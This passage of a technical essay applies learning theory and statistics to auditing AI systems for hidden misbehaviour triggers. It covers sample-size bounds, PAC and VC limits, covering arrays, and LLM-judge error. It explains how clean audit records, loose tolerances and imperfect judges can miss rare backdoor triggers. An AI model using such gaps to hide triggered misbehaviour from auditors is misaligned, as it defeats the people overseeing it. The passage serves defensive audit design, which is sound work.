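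Defenders of the standard reply that an investigator can have aims besides convergence, and that these do constrain short-run conjectures. One such aim is to change conjectures as seldom as possible. An auditor who has seen only clean probes might conjecture that the system misbehaves somewhere. If the system has no triggers, the auditor must eventually switch to conjecturing that it never misbehaves, or stay wrong forever. After the switch, a failure may turn up and force a second change. An auditor who starts with the conjecture that the system never misbehaves needs at most one change.

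The Encyclopedia gives a general procedure for finding how many changes an investigator may need. Round 0 removes every hypothesis that some finite record could prove. Round 1 removes every hypothesis that a finite record could prove if the remaining hypotheses were the only possible ones, and later rounds repeat this step. If round n removes the last hypothesis, some method identifies the truth with at most n changes, and no method can guarantee fewer.

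For example, suppose a system has infinitely many possible inputs and at most three triggers. Finding three triggers proves that there are no others, so the procedure removes every three-trigger hypothesis in round 0. It removes two-trigger hypotheses in round 1, one-trigger hypotheses in round 2, and "never" in round 3. The auditor therefore needs at most three changes of conjecture, and can stay within that limit by always conjecturing that the triggers found so far are the only ones. If the auditor knows only that the number of triggers is finite, no record proves any hypothesis, so the procedure removes nothing and the number of changes has no bound.

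A related theorem shows that a method can keep within the smallest possible bound only if every conjecture it makes is the simplest hypothesis that fits the record, where "simplest" means the one that the procedure removes last. After a run of clean probes, that hypothesis is "never misbehaves". The method may conjecture this or make no conjecture, but it may not conjecture that there is a trigger somewhere.

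The recommendation does not suit a safety audit well. It favours "never" because that conjecture leads to fewer revisions, which is no evidence that the system is safe, and it ignores the harm a wrong conjecture does before it is revised. If missing a trigger would be much worse than a false alarm, an auditor may reasonably act as though a trigger exists and accept an extra change of mind. In a later refinement that the Encyclopedia describes, Genin and Kelly count only changes from a true conjecture to a false one. The suspicious auditor does worse by that measure too, because switching to "never" abandons the truth if a trigger does exist.

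### Aiming for the best convergence available

Lin defends a more general reply, in a tradition that he calls *convergentism* and traces to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce justified generalising from experience on the ground that the method, if one keeps to it, must eventually correct any error it causes. Lin's proposal is that a justified method must achieve the strongest form of convergence that the problem allows. For the question of whether all ravens are black, he ranks three forms, from strongest to weakest:

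- *Uniform convergence*: there is a single number n such that, whatever the truth is, the method gives the right answer after n observations and from then on.
- *Pointwise convergence with stability*: whatever the truth is, the method eventually gives the right answer for good, and it never gives up a right answer once it has one.
- *Pointwise convergence*: whatever the truth is, the method eventually gives the right answer for good, but n may depend on what the truth is.

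Gold's standard requires only pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would tell the auditor in advance how many observations are enough, but no method can achieve it here, because for any n, the first white raven could be number n + 1. Pointwise convergence with stability is possible, but this long-run requirement also limits what the investigator may conclude now. Lin shows that it excludes every method that at any stage infers from black ravens alone that some raven is not black. Such a method would have to either keep that conclusion, and be wrong if all ravens are black, or drop it later, which would violate stability if the conclusion was true.

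This answers the charge that anything goes only if one accepts Lin's ranking of forms of convergence, and Lin leaves open what the correct ranking is in general. His standard also allows the auditor to give no opinion for as long as they like. A method that gives no opinion for the first million clean probes and then concludes "never" is convergent and stable, and so is one that concludes "never" after a single clean probe. An auditor deciding whether the evidence is sufficient has to choose between such methods, and Lin's standard does not settle that choice.

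The raven problem also assumes that a white raven, if there is one, would eventually be observed. Lin (2022) drops this assumption in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*. Convergence in every possible case then becomes unachievable, so Lin asks for convergence in "almost every" case instead. Cases in which a white raven stays hidden forever count as negligible in a topological sense, because after any finite record a white raven could still appear. This sense of negligible doesn't measure how probable such cases are, or how much harm a hidden trigger could do.

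Lin notes that even with the assumption in place, every method converges arbitrarily late in some possible cases, or never converges at all, and that no theory of knowledge can avoid this. Zeugmann similarly notes that learning time has no worst-case limit, because the data may begin with any number of uninformative repetitions. A limit on the number of changes of mind doesn't determine when they will happen either. The Encyclopedia describes a method for inferring conservation laws from observed particle reactions that needs at most as many changes as there are known particles, or about 200 in the Standard Model of physics. This bound can't be used to predict when an experiment will produce the reaction that forces the next change.

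An auditor may likewise know that one more failure would settle the rule, but not whether that failure will come on the next probe or after ten million more. To estimate when it will come, the auditor needs to know how likely a probe is to hit a trigger, which depends on how the auditor draws the probes.

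## Bounding error from a finite sample

An auditor who draws every probe independently from one fixed test distribution can reach a definite conclusion after any number of probes. Let q be the probability that a draw lands in the trigger set. The auditor doesn't know q, but can calculate how unlikely a long clean record would be if q were large. For now, we still assume that outputs are deterministic and that the auditor's verdicts are correct.

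### A record with no failures

One draw misses the trigger set with probability 1 − q, so m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m. Suppose the auditor plans to report "q is at most ε" if all m probes come back clean. That report is false only if q is above ε, and in that case the chance of a clean record is below (1 − ε)^m. To keep the chance of a false report within δ, the auditor needs

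(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, which means m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, ln δ / ln(1 − ε) is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 clean probes. For ε = 0.1% and the same δ, the auditor needs 2,995.

When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the requirement becomes roughly m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so m clean probes put an upper limit of about 3/m on the failure rate. This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the rule slightly overstates the limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 test components. The exact upper limit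 is 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%. The test passed because the researchers had set their tolerance at 20% beforehand.

If the auditor in the twenty-feature example drew the 900 clean probes at random, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the trigger set has a probability of at most 0.33%. Its actual probability is 0.024%, so the bound holds even though the system still has 256 triggers.

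Reducing the error bound ε takes far more additional probes than reducing the failure probability δ by the same factor. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifty, raises the requirement for ε = 0.1% from 2,995 probes to 6,905. Cutting ε by the same factor takes fifty times as many probes.

The 95% confidence level describes the auditor's procedure, not the system. Of all audits of systems whose rate exceeds ε, at most 5% will end with a clean record. If an auditor receives only such systems, few reports will be clean, but all of the clean ones will be false. The upper limit is also not an estimate of the system's failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that using the rule of three to assign frequencies can make side effects that were not seen in trials look more common than they are. In the same way,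 an auditor who stops after 100 clean probes has to report a limit of 3%, but has no reason to think that the system fails that often.

A clean run on existing tests can be strong evidence about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to public test suites. A clean result on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, if those requests count as independent draws. A system that fails on 0.1% of such requests would still produce a clean result 59% of the time. Kaur also calculates how much a clean AdvBench run should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, it shifts the odds towards the lower one by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

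### Some failures, and the choice of inequality

If k of the m probes fail, the exact upper limit is the highest rate at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least δ. A computer finds it from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of failures. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates these limits at 90% confidence. For 300 probes, the limit is 0.8% with no failures, 1.3% with one and 5.1% with ten. An auditor can therefore still bound the failure rate after one failure, but needs more probes to reach the same bound. To allow for one failure and still claim 0.1% at 95% confidence, the auditor has to plan about 4,740 probes instead of 2,995.

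Textbooks often give a simpler formula, *Hoeffding's bound*, in which the upper limit is the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). It is correct but can be much higher than necessary. For 2,995 clean probes it gives 2.2%, while the exact calculation gives 0.1%. To reach 0.1% with Hoeffding's bound, the auditor would need about 1.5 million clean probes.

The difference arises because a count of failures varies a lot from sample to sample if a system fails half the time, but hardly at all if it almost never fails. Hoeffding's bound leaves the same margin in both cases. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) gives an example where this matters little. For a weather forecaster who was wrong on 38 days out of 100, Hoeffding's bound puts the true error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact bound puts it between 30% and 47%. Safety audits look for failure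 rates near zero, where the two bounds differ most.

Another common method adds two standard deviations to the average, as if the results followed a bell curve, and can set the upper limit too low. With no failures, the observed average and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper limit is zero after any number of probes, even five. The exact calculation avoids both this false certainty and the extra probes that Hoeffding's bound requires, and it takes a computer no noticeable time.

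### Choosing a rule after seeing the results

So far the auditor has tested a claim chosen in advance, that the system never misbehaves, and bounded how often that claim is wrong. To learn *when* the system misbehaves, the auditor must choose a rule after seeing the results, and the bound has to account for that choice.

Suppose the true rule is in a finite hypothesis class H with |H| rules, and the auditor picks any rule that agrees with all m probes. Call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of inputs from the test distribution.

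1. A particular bad rule agrees with one random probe with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them agrees with every probe is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H| e^(−εm).
3. If this is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every bad rule has failed somewhere, and whichever rule the auditor picks is a good one.

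Solving |H| e^(−εm) ≤ δ for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The class in the twenty-feature example has 3²⁰ + 1 rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is 21.97. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the auditor needs (21.97 + 3.00)/0.01, or 2,497 probes. The table compares this with testing a rule that the auditor fixed beforehand. In both cases, δ is 5% and the rule agrees with every probe.

| Tolerated error ε | Rule fixed beforehand | Rule chosen afterwards from 3²⁰ + 1 |
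|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 24,968 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 249,680 |

Choosing among 3.5 billion rules multiplies the number of probes needed by a little more than eight. The increase is this small because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|. The extra probes are needed because any one rule with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of surviving 299 probes, and with so many candidates, some bad ones could easily survive.

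An auditor can often avoid most of this extra probing, for example by finding a rule by any method, committing to it, and then testing it on 299 fresh probes. Langford's version of the zero-failure bound requires only that whoever chose the rule had not seen the test examples. It needs no hypothesis class, so it holds even if the true rule is one the auditor never considered. However, the rule may fail the test, and an auditor who then revises it and tests again needs to correct for the repeated testing. The finite-class bound, by contrast, guarantees before the first probe that any rule that fits will be good enough.

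The other way is to divide δ unequally among the rules, instead of equally as in the derivation. The auditor must assign the shares before seeing any results. An auditor who expects the system to be well behaved could reserve half of δ for "never misbehaves" and spread the rest over the other rules. After 368 clean probes, the auditor can then claim an error of at most 1% for "never", and can still choose another rule if failures turn up. The other rules now need 2,567 probes instead of 2,497. Langford calls the general result the *Occam's Razor bound*.

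### Infinite classes

If the class is infinite, ln|H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, then replaces ln|H|. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels (Skalse 2023, *VC Theory Overview*). The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, so it measures how many results the class could fit no matter what they were.

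The agent that accepts expired credentials up to some number of days out of date is an example, with infinitely many possible limits. Some limits allow a credential three days out of date and others don't, so the class shatters one input. But no limit allows a credential ten days out of date while rejecting one three days out of date, so the class shatters no pair, and its VC dimension is 1. An auditor with random labelled probes can therefore learn this class to any stated accuracy.

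By contrast, the class of systems with finitely many triggers has infinite VC dimension. For any finite set of inputs and any way of labelling them as triggers or non-triggers, some rule in the class produces that labelling. Skalse reports the theorem that a class is PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, so this class has no PAC guarantee, even though it is easy to identify in the limit.

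For a class of VC dimension d, the number of probes that suffices grows roughly in proportion to d/ε, with an extra logarithmic factor. Some rules and distributions require about that many, but these are worst cases. Skalse notes that for neural networks the bounds require far more data than the networks need in practice, because a network can represent many functions that never come up. An auditor who describes failures with a large neural network may therefore find a rule that works well but that the VC bound cannot certify with a feasible number of probes. The auditor can certify the rule with fresh test probes instead, and a 1% error bound again takes 299 of them.

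### What "approximately" permits

The auditor in the twenty-feature example now draws 2,497 inputs uniformly at random, the number the bound requires for ε = 1%. The probability that none of them is in the trigger set is (1 − 1/4,096)^2,497, or about 54%.

So in more than half of such audits, the auditor sees no failure, wrongly concludes that the system never misbehaves, and still meets the PAC standard, because that conclusion is wrong on only 0.024% of inputs and the standard allowed 1%. None of these audits counts toward the 5% chance of failure that the standard also allows. The auditor chose an error tolerance too loose to distinguish a system with this fault from one with no fault.

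To hit a trigger with 95% probability, the auditor would need about 12,270 probes. To guarantee the exact rule, the auditor would have to set ε below the probability of a single input, so that even one mislabelled input would exceed the tolerance. The formula for a finite class then requires about 26 million random probes, 25 times as many as it would take to try each input once.

Skalse points out that a PAC learner need never propose the true rule, even with infinitely many examples, as long as its error is small, so more data doesn't turn this standard into Gold's. A PAC guarantee therefore gives an auditor no assurance of finding a specific rare failure unless ε is below that failure's probability.

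### What "distribution-free" means

Learning theorists call PAC bounds *distribution-free* because the auditor can use the same formula for any test distribution without knowing anything about it. The resulting bound applies only to error on that distribution. An auditor who draws 299 clean probes from customer emails learns that at most 1% of customer emails cause failures. If the probes are random strings instead, the auditor learns the same about random strings and nothing about emails. A limit on q therefore doesn't limit r, the probability of a trigger in deployment.

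*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a PAC bound to decide how many random tests a program needs. Its first example is a short program that classifies a triangle from its three side lengths. The code has 16 blocks, each of which a test either executes or skips. The paper treats the pattern of which blocks always run and which never run as a rule of the same form as in the twenty-feature example, so there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible rules. With ε and δ both at 10%, the formula gives 199 tests.

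If each side is a random whole number from 1 to 10, a test produces an equilateral triangle with probability 1%. In the researchers' run, the code for that case first ran on test 112, but another set of 199 tests would miss it about 14% of the time. If the sides range from 1 to 100, the probability falls to 0.01%, and 199 tests miss the case 98% of the time. The formula still gives 199 tests, and the guarantee is equally valid, because it bounds error under the new distribution, where equilateral triangles can contribute very little.

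Walkinshaw and colleagues then tried the method on real software. For each of 7,198 Java classes, they calculated the number of tests required with ε and δ at 10%, ran that many random tests, and compared them with a set twice as large. Excluding the 4.7% of cases where test generation crashed or ran out of time, the median gain in code coverage from doubling the tests was no more than 10 percentage points for 99.7% of the classes. The larger sets also caught hardly any more artificial bugs. In a driving simulator, where a single test can take minutes, random samples of the calculated size covered almost the same code as all 2,400 available runs.

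These results show that the formula gives a workable stopping point for ordinary coverage, but they are weaker evidence about rare behaviour. The larger test sets came from the same distribution, so code that runs once in a million tests would be missing from both. The theorem also doesn't fully support this use, because it limits how often a further test would break the pattern seen so far, for example by running a new block, but not how much new code that test would run. The researchers recognise that a very unlikely condition could open up a large part of a program, and suspect that this explains the 22 Java classes where the bound failed. An audit of an AI system has the same weakness if one rare input leads to a range of behaviour that the auditor has never seen.

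### When outputs vary

The zero-failure bound holds for random outputs with the same arithmetic. The auditor counts a fresh input and a fresh run together as one probe, and q is the probability that such a pair fails. Langford's proof covers this case because it allows random labels. Its only unverifiable assumption is that the examples are drawn independently.

If a model's outputs vary between runs, a failure rate of 0.1% could mean that one input in a thousand always fails, or that every input fails once in a thousand runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, with 20 combinations of random seed and *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the outputs are. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, a single run agreed with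 the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Some of the variation came from the language model that judged the responses, not from the models under test.

Larsen concludes that testing each request once is insufficient, which is right if the auditor wants a verdict on each request. For estimating an average failure rate, one run on each of 2,995 fresh inputs is a good sample, provided the auditor uses the temperature that users will get. Running 599 inputs five times each also gives 2,995 outputs but usually less information, because runs on the same input tend to agree.

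Kaur gives a case where this makes a published figure hard to use. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that, when evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This puts the share of prompts with such a response between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But users would experience the share of responses that were harmful, and that can't be worked out from the numbers given.

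Different prompts can also be too similar, since test suites often contain many variants of one template. If each template has c variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, a sample of m prompts carries roughly as much information as m/(1 + (c − 1)ρ) independent probes. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a set of 2,995 prompts is equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and a clean record supports a limit of about 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Kaur treats this formula as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure.

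Randomness is a bigger problem for learning a rule than for testing a rate. If the same input fails only some of the time, no rule of the kind considered so far fits every result, so the auditor can only look for the one with the fewest errors. According to Skalse, the number of probes then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. At ε = 1%, this multiplies the number of probes by 100, ignoring differences in the constants.

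### When the judge makes mistakes

In large audits the judge is usually a language model, and its mistakes can invalidate the bound. Two numbers describe them. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags wrongly. If the system's failure rate is q, the judge flags a share

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × q

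of all outputs. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. After 2,995 probes with no flags, the auditor can conclude that the *flagged* rate is at most 0.1%. The failure rate is then at most 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%. To get back to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,744 probes.

That correction is small, but it depends on knowing that the judge catches 80% of failures. If the judge has caught 80 of 100 known failures, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it catches at least about 72%. The limit on the failure rate then rises to 0.14%, and the allowed chance of error rises to 10%, because either of the two statements could be false. The known failures must also resemble those in the audit. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on records of agents at work, a judge that looked only at outcomes caught 34% of cases where the agent had used the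 wrong tool. Three other language-model judges caught all of them, and a set of hand-written rules caught none. A catch rate of 34% would raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.29%, and with a catch rate of zero, a clean record would set no limit on the failure rate.

False alarms are a greater problem when failures are rare. With an FPR of 1%, the judge would flag about 30 of 2,995 outputs from a system that never fails. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) account for this by using the formula above to convert the tolerated failure rate into a tolerated flag rate. They estimate the judge's two error rates from a small set of human-labelled outputs and make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates.

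If the tolerance is 0.1% and the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the auditor must distinguish the tolerated flag rate of 1.079% from a flawless system's 1%. Even if both error rates are known exactly, a flawless system needs about 46,000 probes for an even chance of passing. If the auditor has to estimate the FPR, they need about 43,000 outputs that people have labelled good, however many outputs the judge labels. It would be far cheaper to have people label 2,995 outputs without the judge.

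Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for when the judge is worth using. At low failure rates, it can hold only if the judge's false positive rate is roughly below the failure rate. Their method is better suited to common failures. Their synthetic example uses a tolerance of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare. For a rare failure, an auditor can do better by having people check every flagged output. With about 30 flags in 2,995 probes, this takes an afternoon and removes the false alarms, so the auditor only has to correct for failures the judge missed.

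A single pair of error rates may also hide variation, since judges make more errors on some outputs than on others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) groups the outputs by the judge's stated confidence and estimates the error rates within each group. It also restricts the rates to a plausible range, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimates vary less. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A safety claim still needs an upper limit on the failure rate with a stated chance of error, which an accurate estimate alone does not provide.

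High agreement between the judge and human raters doesn't remove the need for a correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that judges with high agreement scores can still lead to many false findings of a difference between systems, and that on rating scales this risk can be highest when agreement is high. The human labels are also imperfect. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that an auditor who treats them as the truth measures how well the judge agrees with people, not how often it is right. The auditor can correct for this if the human error rates are known and the judge's errors are independent of the human ones. If convincing but harmful answers tend to fool both the judge and the human raters, the correction fails, and the answers that both miss are never counted as failures.

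## Finding a rule for when to stop

The enumeration learner eventually reaches the exact rule, but the auditor can't tell when it has ("no bell tolls", in William James's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A random sample of fixed size has a known stopping point but can easily miss every trigger. To get both the exact rule and a stopping point, an auditor has to assume more, either about which rules are possible or about how likely each input is. Without further assumptions, the auditor can still stop, but only with a rule that is approximately right.

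Except where noted, we still assume that outputs are deterministic and that the auditor's verdicts are correct.

### Limiting how complicated the rule can be

Finite identification allows the learner one guess, which must be correct. The computer scientist Yasuhito Mukouchi proved that this is possible exactly when every rule in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of labelled inputs that fits that rule and no other in the class, and an algorithm can compute it. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval take this theorem as their starting point in *Finite identification with positive and with complete data*. The auditor probes until the record contains some rule's tell-tale, and then announces that rule. The condition is necessary because without a tell-tale another rule could still fit the record, which is also why a clean record gives no signal to stop. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025)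 proves a version of this equivalence for possible states of the world and the observations that hold in them.

A finite class always meets the condition, since the auditor can pick one distinguishing input for each pair of rules, but the tell-tales may be very large. In the twenty-feature example, a rule with twelve conditions has a tell-tale of 21 inputs: one trigger and the twenty inputs that differ from it in a single feature. The tell-tale for "never misbehaves" has to include at least one trigger of every other rule. Because each input is the only trigger of some rule, this tell-tale consists of all 1,048,576 inputs.

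Suppose now that the auditor can assume that misbehaviour depends on at most twelve features. Every possible rule then has at least 256 triggers, and a much smaller set of inputs can include one from each. It only has to contain every combination of values for every choice of twelve features, because a rule with fewer conditions covers some of these combinations entirely. Engineers call such a test set a *covering array* and use it to find faults that appear only when several components interact. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, present a standard argument for how large the set must be:

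1. There are 125,970 ways to choose twelve features out of twenty, and 4,096 ways to set their values, which makes 515,973,120 combinations.
2. A random input contains a given combination with probability 1/4,096, so N random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − 1/4,096)^N.
3. The expected number of missed combinations is therefore 515,973,120 × (1 − 1/4,096)^N. This falls below 1 at N = 82,163.
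4. The number of missed combinations is a whole number. If its average is below 1, at least one set of 82,163 inputs misses none.

This proves that a suitable set exists, but a particular random set of that size may still have gaps. With 94,432 random inputs, the chance of any gap is at most 5%, and a computer can check for gaps before the audit starts. Sarkar and Colbourn also give a two-stage method that needs fewer inputs. About 48,100 random inputs leave about 4,100 combinations uncovered on average, and adding one input designed to cover each of those combinations brings the total to about 52,200.

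This example also has a set that needs no search, consisting of all 15,504 + 38,760 = 54,264 inputs in which exactly 5 or exactly 14 features are present. If any twelve features are fixed at any values, with a of them present, the other eight can bring the total to any number from a to a + 8. Since a lies between 0 and 12, that range always includes 5 or 14.

Testing these inputs takes about fifteen hours at one probe a second. If none of them triggers misbehaviour, the auditor has proved that the system never misbehaves, without assuming anything about a distribution. If one does, twenty more probes give the exact rule. The Encyclopedia calls a claim *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. The claim that the system never misbehaves is decidable here because a trigger can depend on at most twelve features. Finding no misbehaviour also rules out any number of separate triggers,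 provided that each stays within that limit.

The conclusion depends on the limit being correct. A rule with thirteen conditions might require six features to be present and seven to be absent. Each of its triggers would then have between 6 and 13 features present, so the 54,264 inputs would include none of them. A random set of 82,163 inputs would miss a particular rule of this kind only about once in 23,000 tries. An auditor who isn't sure of the limit may therefore prefer the larger random set, or raise the limit to thirteen, which takes 77,520 inputs with the same construction.

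A tighter limit makes the test set far smaller. If misbehaviour depends on at most six features, the two-stage bound is about 735 inputs, so 900 well-chosen clean probes would have been conclusive. If it depends on at most two, a formula that Sarkar and Colbourn quote gives an exact minimum of eight inputs. However, an auditor rarely has a good reason to believe the limit, or a complete list of the features that could matter.

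When outputs vary from run to run, covering each combination once is not enough. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) studies test sets that cover every combination several times. Such a set can take fewer inputs than repeating a single-coverage set, because an input that repeats some combinations also covers new ones. For combinations of six factors out of 2,000, each with seven possible values, the paper's upper bound rises from 5.96 million inputs for single coverage to 9.07 million for tenfold coverage. In the twenty-feature example, about 126,000 inputs are enough for fivefold coverage, while running the set of 82,163 five times would take 410,815. If the system misbehaves on half of its runs when the trigger is present, and the runs are independent, fivefold coverage has about a 97% chance or more of revealing a given trigger.

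An auditor who sees only reports of failures gets a stopping signal much less often. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval show that a finite class is finitely identifiable from such reports exactly when no rule's trigger set lies inside another's. The twenty-feature class fails this test even with the limit, because adding a condition to a rule always produces a smaller trigger set inside the original. Requiring a stopping signal means allowing the auditor no changes of conjecture. *Inductive Inference with Bounded Mind Changes* shows that, for learners of this kind, each additional change allowed makes more classes learnable.

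There is also no weakest assumption that guarantees a signal to stop. De Jongh and Vargas Sandoval prove that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, one can add another rule to any class that is finitely identifiable from labelled probes, and the larger class will still be finitely identifiable.

### Knowing how likely a trigger is

Some auditors can't choose the inputs and have to learn from those that arrive. Zeugmann describes a standard for this situation called *stochastic finite learning*. The learner receives random examples, decides when to stop, and gives a single answer. That answer must be exactly the true rule with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stronger than a PAC guarantee, but the learner needs some knowledge of the distribution.

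The method turns a learner that converges in the limit into one that stops:

1. Calculate an upper bound E on the average number of examples the learner needs to converge, valid for every rule and distribution considered possible.
2. A quantity that is never negative can reach twice its average at most half the time. After 2E examples, the learner has therefore converged with probability at least 1/2.
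3. Continue for t blocks of 2E examples each. If any one block would have been enough by itself, the whole record is enough. The chance that every block falls short is at most 2^(−t).

The last step requires the learner to be *conservative*, meaning that it keeps a conjecture until an example contradicts it. The learner must also be *rearrangement-independent*, meaning that its conjecture depends on which examples it has seen and how many, but not on their order. Without these properties, the auditor has only the bound from step 2, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of log(1/δ).

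In the twenty-feature example, Zeugmann's learner conjectures "never" until the first failure and then drops conditions just as the auditor who learned from incident reports did. It is conservative, because it changes its conjecture only when a failure contradicts it. It is rearrangement-independent, because its conjecture contains exactly the conditions shared by all the failures so far.

With uniform inputs, each failure after the first has an even chance of differing from the first on any given irrelevant feature. Zeugmann's theorem implies that the learner needs at most log₂ 8 + 3 = 6 failures on average. Failures occur about once in 4,096 draws, so the learner converges within 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 probes on average. For 95% confidence, t must be 5, since 2^(−5) is about 3%. The auditor can therefore stop after 2 × 5 × 24,576 = 245,760 probes.

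The theorem assumes independent uniform draws. Its bound also depends on how many conditions the true rule has, which the auditor doesn't know. If rules are limited to twelve conditions, the auditor can use the bound for twelve, because the bound is lower for every rule with fewer. Without a limit, the true rule might have twenty conditions and a single trigger, and the stopping point would come after more probes than there are inputs. So in this example the method needs a restricted class as well as a known distribution.

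The general tail bound is also far from tight. A direct calculation for this learner shows that about 47,200 uniform probes are enough for 95% confidence. An auditor who can choose inputs after the first failure needs only about 12,290 probes, which is enough random draws to hit a trigger with 95% probability, plus the twenty single-feature changes. The covering set gives certainty with 54,264 probes. Zeugmann's method is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who controls the inputs.

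It is most naturally used with inputs that arrive from outside, where the auditor has to assume the distribution instead of setting it. Zeugmann gives a version for inputs in which each feature is present independently with some probability p. If the rule requires twelve features to be present, lowering p from 1/2 to 1/4 raises the bound on the average from 24,576 to about 218 million. In more than 98% of such audits, an auditor who wrongly assumed uniform inputs and stopped at 245,760 would have seen no failure and announced "never" with a stated confidence of 95%.

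Knowledge of the distribution can also provide a stopping rule where PAC learning provides none. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever a prompt fits a template with blanks, where any text can fill a blank but repeated blanks must match. Even the class of templates with one kind of blank has infinite VC dimension, so no PAC guarantee covers all distributions. Zeugmann presents a learner that finds the exact template from failing prompts alone and has a rule for when to stop. It relies mainly on the shortest failing prompts, where each blank holds a single character, so it needs a lower bound on how often blanks are filled this way. The number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of different blanks, and Zeugmann judges the learner for the full class of templates not yet good enough for practical use.

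### Replacing the perfect teacher with random tests

An auditor may have no limit on the rule and no reason to trust a particular distribution. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied learners that can question a teacher. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a rule and asks whether it is exactly right. The teacher either says yes or gives an input on which the rule is wrong. The enumeration learner could ask such a teacher about each conjecture in turn and stop when the teacher says yes.

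No one can answer that question for an AI system, so Angluin replaced it with random tests. The auditor makes a conjecture and draws a batch of fresh inputs. If the conjecture predicts every result in the batch, the auditor stops. If any prediction is wrong, that input serves as the teacher's counterexample, and the auditor revises the conjecture and draws a new batch.

The batches have to grow. A rule that is wrong on slightly more than 1% of inputs passes a batch of 299 about 5% of the time. If ten conjectures in a row are that bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The auditor avoids this by giving each batch a share of the allowed error: δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and δ/2^i for batch i. The shares add up to δ, so the chance of ever accepting a bad rule is at most δ, however many conjectures the auditor makes. By the zero-failure bound, batch i needs about

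(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

probes. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the exact sizes are 368, 437, 505 and so on, with about 69 more probes in each new batch.

In the twenty-feature example, an auditor who makes the single-feature changes after a failure needs at most two batches, or 825 probes. An auditor who only drops conditions as counterexamples come in may need ten conjectures and up to 6,777 probes. But with uniform inputs, the first batch includes an input from the trigger set only about 9% of the time, so either auditor will probably stop at the wrong conjecture, "never".

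The enumeration learner gains the most from this. If the true rule is number n on its list, it needs at most n batches, because each failed batch permanently eliminates at least one wrong rule. It therefore always stops, and its final rule comes with a PAC guarantee. This works even for the class of systems with finitely many triggers, for which no sample size fixed in advance is enough. But the auditor doesn't know n, and so can't tell in advance how many batches the audit might need.

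### Looking at the results more than once

Auditors often check results while an audit is still running and stop when the record looks good enough. This is harmless if they make a claim only when there have been no failures since the start. The upper limit they can claim for the failure rate falls as the clean record grows. A claim is false only if this limit is below the true failure rate, and the chance that the record stays clean long enough for that to happen is at most δ. Any later false claim would require the same clean record, so it doesn't add to the risk.

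A problem arises when the auditor continues after a failure. An auditor who dismisses each failure as a glitch and restarts the count will always get 299 clean probes in a row eventually, even if the system fails 1% of the time. At that failure rate, it takes about 1,900 probes on average. The same thing happens if developers respond to each failure with a patch that doesn't lower the failure rate, and the auditor then tests again at the full 5%.

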